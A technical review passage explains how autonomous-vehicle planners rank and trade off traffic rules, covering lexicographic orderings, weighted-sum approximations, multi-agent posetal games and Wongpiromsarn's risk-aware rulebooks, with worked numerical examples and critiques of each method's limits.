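The search requires the car to know from the start where everyone will be. In the July 2021 extension, Xiao and colleagues added an online version in which the car detects objects only within 20 m. A rule about pedestrians enters the ranking when the car detects a pedestrian and drops out when there is none. The controller looks 10 seconds ahead, assuming that others continue with their current controls. It first plans a smooth path along the lane without the rules, then changes the planned controls as little as it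 can to satisfy the rules. If it cannot satisfy them all, it relaxes one class of rules after another, starting with the lowest-ranked, so it needs far fewer attempts than the full search.

The extension also changed how trajectories are compared. In the conference version, two trajectories were equivalent if they had the same score in the most important class of rules they broke, even if one also braked harshly for no reason. The extension goes on to compare less important classes until it finds a difference.

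Under the original ranking, the online car stopped behind the parked vehicle even in the first scenario. The researchers moved the parked vehicles slightly off the center of the lane in the first two scenarios so that it could pass. In the third they relaxed lane keeping by hand, against the ranking. The car then got through each time, but more slowly than with full information:

| Scenario | Minimum-speed score, online | Minimum-speed score, offline |
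|---|---|---|
| 1 (parked vehicle moved) | 0.622 | 0.441 |
| 2 (parked vehicles moved) | 0.722 | 0.528 |
| 3 (lane keeping relaxed by hand) | 0.603 | 0.359 |

Each online step took about 0.9 seconds to compute. A car at 4 m/s travels 3.6 m in that time, so this version was too slow for real traffic. The researchers expected a better solver to make it faster.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that their ranking might not produce reasonable driving, and proposed a "reach goal" rule above lane keeping. If arriving at any time satisfied this rule, the car would have no reason to leave its lane just to save time, whereas it would have one if Collin and colleagues' "zero time" rule were in the same position.

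### Replacing the search with a single cost

The standard way to optimize under a strict ranking solves only N problems, one per rule. It minimizes violation of the most important rule, holds it at that level, then does the same for the next rule. Solving N problems is still demanding for a car that replans several times a second. *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints* (Halder, Christ and Althoff, 2023) combined a strict ranking with optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, and with rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) used a single reward that gives a large bonus for each rule satisfied, with bigger bonuses for more important rules, and adds the average margin by which the trajectory meets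 or misses all the rules.

*Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli, 2024) proves that this reward can contradict the ranking. If two trajectories break the same rules, they get equal bonuses and their rewards differ only in the average margin, so a big difference on a minor rule can outweigh a small one on a major rule.

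Their own cost function is a weighted sum whose weights grow during the optimization. For N rules, the most important has weight λ^N, the next λ^(N−1), and so on down to λ. Suppose that, with two rules, one trajectory breaks the top rule by 0.01 and another breaks the lower rule by 5. At λ = 100 their costs are 100 and 500, so the sum wrongly ranks the first as better. At λ = 1,000 the costs are 10,000 and 5,000, which gives the correct order. If the first trajectory broke the top rule by only 0.0001, λ would have to be above 50,000. No fixed value works for every pair of trajectories, but for any given pair the order becomes correct once λ is large enough.

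Penlington and colleagues give two algorithms. The first solves the whole problem for each value of λ before raising it. The second, which is faster, raises λ while the solver is still running. As λ grows, the solutions approach those in which the most important broken rule ranks as low as possible, but they may still break rules by more than necessary.

They tested both algorithms in simulation with five rules. When a jaywalker froze in front of a car traveling at 50 km/h, too fast to stop, the car swerved into the opposing lane and came back, but at 18 km/h it stopped. In another test, the car was still in the opposing lane after overtaking. Veer and colleagues' method kept it there because going straight broke one fewer rule than moving back. Both new algorithms returned it to its own lane because the rule about driving in the correct direction outranked the rule about staying centered.

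The trajectories in these tests extended only 1.5 seconds ahead, in three steps, and Penlington and colleagues report no running times. They warn that large multipliers may cause numerical instability. With a dozen rules and λ = 1,000, the top weight is 10^36 and the bottom one is 1,000. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so whenever the car noticeably breaks the top rule, the contributions of the lowest rules are lost to rounding. The proof also assumes that a rule's slope is zero only where the car satisfies the rule. When a collision is unavoidable, the slope can also be zero at the least bad outcome, so the guarantee may not cover some of the cases where a ranking matters most.

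Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, gave up strict priority among rules for faster computation. Their controller, developed mainly at the Daimler Truck subsidiary TORC Robotics, solves one optimization problem in place of the whole search. Ten times a second, it plans the next three seconds. It sorts nine kinds of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. All rules in a tier share one slack at each time step, and the cost function weights the squared slacks by 10^8, 10^5, 10^2 and 1, in that order.

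The team tested the controller in simulation on 150 complex scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a set of recordings of real traffic. The median solve took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. With a 90-millisecond limit, after which the controller uses the best plan found so far, the slowest took 104 milliseconds. Compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules averaged 93.6%, against 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and less than 92% for two simpler planners. The controller also had the human's path as a weak guide. Its compliance with the rules on non-traversable surfaces, speed limits and the drivable area was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the human's.

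The ordering of the weights mattered. When the team gave all four tiers the same weight, the gap to the human driver on those 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. With all four weights raised to 10^8, the gap was 1.03 points, so heavier penalties without an order didn't help.

But this is still a weighted sum, and Hajieghrary and colleagues describe it as a bias toward the ranking rather than a guarantee. With their weights, going 1 cm past the road-edge margin adds the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by about 0.3 m/s for the same time step. The safety rules also share a slack variable, so once one rule has forced the slack up, the car can break the others by the same number at no extra penalty. That number has different units for different rules, such as square meters for the collision rule and meters for the road-edge rule. Twelve of the 25 rules in the team's evaluation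 have no term of their own in the controller, including those on stop signs and on yielding at crosswalks. The simulator also gave the car perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and the solve times come from a workstation, not a vehicle's computer.

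## To 2026: the mathematics of rule rankings and of uncertain outcomes

The planners described so far put the rules, or classes of rules, in a single order before computing anything. In February 2026, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli published *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, a more general treatment that also covers incomparable rules. It assumes that each plan has a known outcome. Wongpiromsarn dropped that assumption in two more papers that year.

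### Logic, costs and constraints as rulebooks

Engineers use several mathematical languages to specify what a robot should do. Some use temporal logic, which expresses requirements such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually reach the goal". Others minimize a cost function or impose constraints. According to Iowa State University, the February paper expresses all three in one framework, so engineers don't have to choose between them.

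A rule can be any function that gives a non-negative score, which makes the translation fairly direct:

| Method | Equivalent rulebook |
|---|---|
| Ranked temporal-logic formulas | One rule per formula, scored for instance by the time spent violating it |
| Strict ranking of costs | One rule per cost, all in a single line |
| Weighted sum of costs | Rules of equal rank, merged with weights |
| Hard constraint plus a cost | A rule for the constraint, ranked above a rule for the cost |

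If some plan satisfies the hard constraint, the last rulebook selects the same plan as ordinary constrained optimization. If no plan does, the rulebook still selects the plan that breaks the constraint least.

The February paper also proves that any rulebook can be refined into a total order, which ranks all the rules in a single sequence. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on this result. A plan is optimal if no other plan is strictly better, and any plan that is optimal under the refined rulebook is also optimal under the original. Designers can therefore leave some priorities undecided and still use a planner that requires a total order.

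But a total order finds only some of the optimal plans. In the parked-truck example, trajectory x broke the lane rule by 1 and trajectory y broke the clearance rule by 1. If a third trajectory, w, breaks each rule by 0.6, all three are optimal, because the two rules are incomparable. Ranking lane keeping first selects y, and ranking clearance first selects x, so neither ranking selects w. No weighted sum selects w either. With weights a and b, the total is a for x, b for y, and 0.6a + 0.6b for w, and w's total is always more than the smaller of a and b.

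This matters when someone judges a car's behavior after a crash. A car that chose w complied with the rulebook, but an investigator who used one total order would conclude it should have acted differently. Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that the framework identifies all the optimal actions instead of computing a single best one, which she said is especially important for analyzing incidents. She said the algorithms outperformed standard planning methods in situations where those methods break down. The article doesn't include the methods' names or any figures, so it is weak evidence of how well the algorithms would work with a large rulebook.

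### Which rules permit an efficient search

The February paper followed earlier work on planning with ranked rules. In *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues (2020) wrote each rule as a temporal-logic formula with a priority and a weight. For a particular class of these formulas, they developed an efficient planner that uses incremental sampling, repeatedly adding sampled states to its search. In *Hierarchical Multiobjective Shortest Path Problems*, Slutsky, Yershov and colleagues (2021) studied shortest paths with ranked objectives.

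Wongpiromsarn explains that the February algorithms require additive rules, meaning that the score for a whole trajectory must equal the sum of the scores for its parts. A shortest-path search keeps only the best route to each intermediate point, which works only if a route that is worse up to that point can't turn out better in the end.

Suppose the top rule scores a car's highest excess over the speed limit, and the rule below it scores delay. Route p reaches the halfway point with a highest excess of 3 km/h and a delay of 10 seconds, and route q with a highest excess of 5 km/h and a delay of 2 seconds. Route p is better on the top rule, so the search discards q. But on the second half of the trip, which is the same for both routes, the car has to exceed the limit by 6 km/h. Both routes then tie on the top rule at 6 km/h, and q would have been the better choice because its delay is shorter.

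If the top rule instead scored the seconds spent above the limit, the second half would add the same number to both routes' scores, and the better route would still rank higher. The speeding rule that Censi and colleagues suggested in 2019 multiplies the time above the limit by the largest excess, so it is not additive either.

Incomparable rules cause a different problem. The search may have to keep many routes, because it can discard one only if another is strictly better or has the same scores. For example, a route might involve 20 choices in a row, each adding a penalty to either lane keeping or clearance, with the penalty doubling from 1 to 524,288. Every combination gives a different lane-keeping score, and the two scores always add to 1,048,575. A route that does better on one rule therefore does worse on the other, so all 1,048,576 routes are optimal. Under a total order, all optimal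 routes have identical scores, so the search needs to keep only one set of scores for each point.

### Several agents with ranked goals

Other road users have their own goals and react to the car. *Posetal Games* (Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own partially ordered set (poset) of objectives, in which some objectives may not be ranked against each other. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent can get a strictly better outcome by changing only its own action.

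The paper's refinement theorem shows that adding detail to the agents' rankings can remove equilibria but never create new ones. A refinement keeps every strict preference, so if an agent could improve its outcome under the original ranking, it could make the same improvement under the refined one. Every equilibrium under the refined rankings is therefore also an equilibrium under the original ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any equilibrium survives the refinement.

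*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) applies this theorem to ships. A regulator ranks general concerns such as collision avoidance, and software derives each ship's ranking for a particular encounter. Operators can add private goals below the legal ones and settle priorities that the law leaves open. By the theorem, every equilibrium of the resulting game is also an equilibrium under the legal rankings alone.

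International rules for ships mostly cover pairs of vessels, so a third vessel can bring the rules into conflict. For example, a ship that is being overtaken must hold its course and speed, but it may also have to turn to starboard for a ship crossing its path. In seven test encounters with up to four ships, Lercher and colleagues could attribute every violation either to a conflict with a rule of higher or incomparable priority or to a situation where no action would satisfy the rule. In every case they tested, they also identified the ships that put their own goals above the law.

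### Turning a range of outcomes into one number

To handle uncertain outcomes, Wongpiromsarn adds two things to each rule: a risk measure, which turns the range of possible violation scores into one number, and a threshold for how much risk is acceptable. With risk measure ρ and threshold γ, the new score of trajectory τ is

r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0),

where r_τ is the uncertain violation score. Each rule can have a different risk measure and threshold.

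The paper discusses four risk measures: the average, the worst case, value at risk, and conditional value at risk. At the 95% level, value at risk is the smallest number that the score has at least a 95% chance of staying at or below, and conditional value at risk is the average score over the worst 5% of outcomes.

Suppose one trajectory has a 1% chance of a violation score of 10 and otherwise scores 0, while another is certain to score 0.2:

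| Risk measure | 1% chance of 10 | Certain 0.2 | Better trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1% chance of 10 |
| Worst case | 10 | 0.2 | Certain 0.2 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 0 | 0.2 | 1% chance of 10 |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | 2 | 0.2 | Certain 0.2 |

The last measure gives 2 because the worst 5% of outcomes consist of 1% with a score of 10 and 4% with a score of 0. (The threshold is zero throughout.)

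Changing the risk measure can change which trajectory is better, even though the rule and the probabilities stay the same. Choosing the risk measure is therefore a safety decision, just as ranking the rules is. A weakness of value at risk is that, at the 95% level, it would still be 0 if the possible score were 1,000 instead of 10.

The risk measure only has to be monotonic, meaning that if one trajectory never scores higher than another, its risk must not be higher. All four measures satisfy this. Each rule again gives every trajectory one non-negative number, so a risk-aware rulebook is itself a rulebook. By Censi and colleagues' theorem, circular preferences therefore can't occur.

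### Thresholds and near-ties

Thresholds also address a problem from the earlier experiments, where a tiny breach of a higher rule outweighed a huge breach of a lower one. An obvious remedy is to treat two scores as tied if they are within, say, 0.1 of each other. This leads to a contradiction. Let three trajectories score as follows, with the top rule compared first:

| Trajectory | Top rule | Lower rule | Top rule after a threshold of 0.1 |
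|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 |

Under the "within 0.1" method, a and b tie on the top rule, so the lower rule decides and b is better than a. In the same way, c is better than b. But a and c differ by 0.16 on the top rule, so that rule decides and a is better than c, which makes the preferences form a cycle.

Wongpiromsarn's thresholds avoid this because they change each score separately, before any comparison. In the last column, a and b have the same score and both beat c. The lower rule then puts b ahead of a, so the order is b, a, c.

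Above the threshold, however, the ranking remains strict. A risk of 0.1601 is worse than a risk of 0.16, and doing better on lower-ranked rules cannot make up for the difference. In an emergency, when every option may exceed the threshold, small differences on the top rule still determine the choice.

Wongpiromsarn calls a trajectory safe if its risk is within the threshold for every rule, and proves that if any safe trajectory exists, the optimal trajectories are exactly the safe ones. The thresholds therefore make all safe trajectories equivalent, even if one is much less risky or more comfortable than the rest. A designer who wants the car to keep improving comfort has to set the comfort rule's threshold at zero.

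### When slowing down makes a collision more likely

The car's own movement may change what other people do. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is traveling at 15 m/s with pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 m ahead. One might stumble into the road whatever the car does, and others might take a slowing car as an invitation to cross. The collision rule scores the square of the impact speed:

| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if they do | Average collision score | Other breaches |
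|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow 1.77 |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 | traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Move 1 m out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | lane keeping 1 |

Braking gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, so the average is worse than for keeping speed. A planner that assumed a fixed 0.1% chance of someone stepping out would calculate an average of 0.175 for gentle braking and wrongly rank it above keeping speed.

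Collision avoidance ranks first and lane keeping second, above traffic flow and comfort, which are incomparable. Each of the four trajectories can come out best:

- **Keep speed** is best if the collision rule uses value at risk at 99.9% with a threshold of zero, which means accepting a 0.1% chance of a collision.
- **Brake hard** is best under a stricter level, if the threshold for leaving the lane is below 1 m.
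- **Move out of the lane** is best under the same stricter level if that threshold is 1 m or more.
- **Brake gently** is best if the collision rule uses the worst case with a threshold of at least 175 but below 225, and the lane threshold is below 1 m.

The threshold of 175 for gentle braking is hard to defend as a safety standard, since that is the score for hitting a pedestrian at about 48 km/h. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is universally best and that the framework makes the reasons for a choice explicit. The example's probabilities are illustrative, and it leaves out oncoming traffic, which would make leaving the lane dangerous. In the real incident behind the example, a Tesla in Romania swerved to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, then hit an oncoming car.

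Another theorem describes the trade-offs behind an optimal trajectory. If a different trajectory has a better risk-aware score on some rule, then in scenarios with positive probability the optimal one must do better on a rule that is not lower in priority. For example, if gentle braking is optimal although keeping speed is better for traffic flow, its advantage is that a collision would be milder if someone stumbled into the road.

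Wongpiromsarn also proves a version that starts from an advantage in a single scenario. This version requires the risk to fall whenever the score falls with positive probability and never rises. Of the four measures, only the average always meets this condition. The worst case stays the same when only milder outcomes improve, and the two tail measures can stay the same when the improvements are outside the tail.

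### Searching when the risks come from a simulator

The February algorithms work for risk-aware rulebooks only if the rules are additive and the risk measure is the average. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn developed a search without these restrictions. The search algorithm proposes a policy (here, a planned path and speeds for the car), and a simulator returns the policy's risk for each rule. Besides these results, the algorithm requires only a limit on how fast the risk can change from one policy to another.

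Suppose the risk changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between policies, and the policy at the center of a region has a risk of 5. If every policy in the region is within one unit of the center, all of them have risks between 3 and 7. The whole region is then acceptable if the threshold is 8. With a threshold of zero, the algorithm can discard the region if it has already found a policy with a risk of 2.5. If it can neither accept nor discard a region, it cuts the region in half and tests the new centers.

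The algorithm works through the rules in order of importance. Once it finds a policy whose risk for a rule is within the threshold, it stops trying to reduce that risk and removes the policies that exceed the threshold. If it finds none, it looks for the policy that exceeds the threshold by the least. It can stop at any time and return a policy, along with an upper bound for each rule on how far the policy is from the best possible.

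Wongpiromsarn proves that these gaps are valid however early the search stops and that, under extra assumptions, they shrink to zero with unlimited computation. Until the gaps reach zero, the algorithm follows the ranking only approximately. It may keep a policy that breaks a higher-ranked rule by slightly more than necessary, then choose that policy because it does better on a lower-ranked rule.

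She first tested the search on a mathematical function with a known minimum. Her search achieved the same gap as a standard method that she had adapted to use thresholds, and it ruled out unsuitable regions faster. A simple grid search found policies of similar quality with half as many evaluations, but gave no guarantee. The function involved only one rule, so this experiment did not test the ranking.

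The second test was a simulated highway merge between two vehicles, whose drivers might react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. Avoiding collisions ranked first, followed by not forcing the rear vehicle to brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The first three rules used conditional value at risk, estimated from 200 simulated combinations of driver behavior.

| Rule | Threshold | Excess at the start | Excess at the end |
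|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Rear vehicle's braking | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 m/s² | 0 |
| Three-second gap | 2 s short | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The algorithm had a budget of 50 milliseconds and found its final policy within 22. That budget excludes the time taken by the simulator, which the algorithm called about 370 times. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network would usually replace the simulator in practice, but she did not test one. The starting policy, which ignored the other vehicles, already met the collision and gap thresholds, so the search had only two rules to improve. The gap threshold was also lenient, because it allowed the car to miss the three-second gap by an average of two seconds in the worst 10% of cases.

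To rank the rules in a single line, Wongpiromsarn merged the front and rear versions of the collision and gap rules by taking the larger score. This merge isn't valid under the 2019 aggregation theorem, but it caused no problem here because the final policy kept the larger score's risk within the threshold, which meant the front and rear risks were within it too.

The guarantees are weaker in the merge than in the theorems. Wongpiromsarn used sampled pairs of policies to estimate how fast each risk can change and added a safety margin, but a steeper change between the samples could invalidate the gaps. The results also include no lower bound for comfort, so another policy might score much better than 0.40. She acknowledges that the gaps don't yet account for errors from using a limited number of simulations or a neural network. The collision risk depends on only the ten worst of the 200 simulations.
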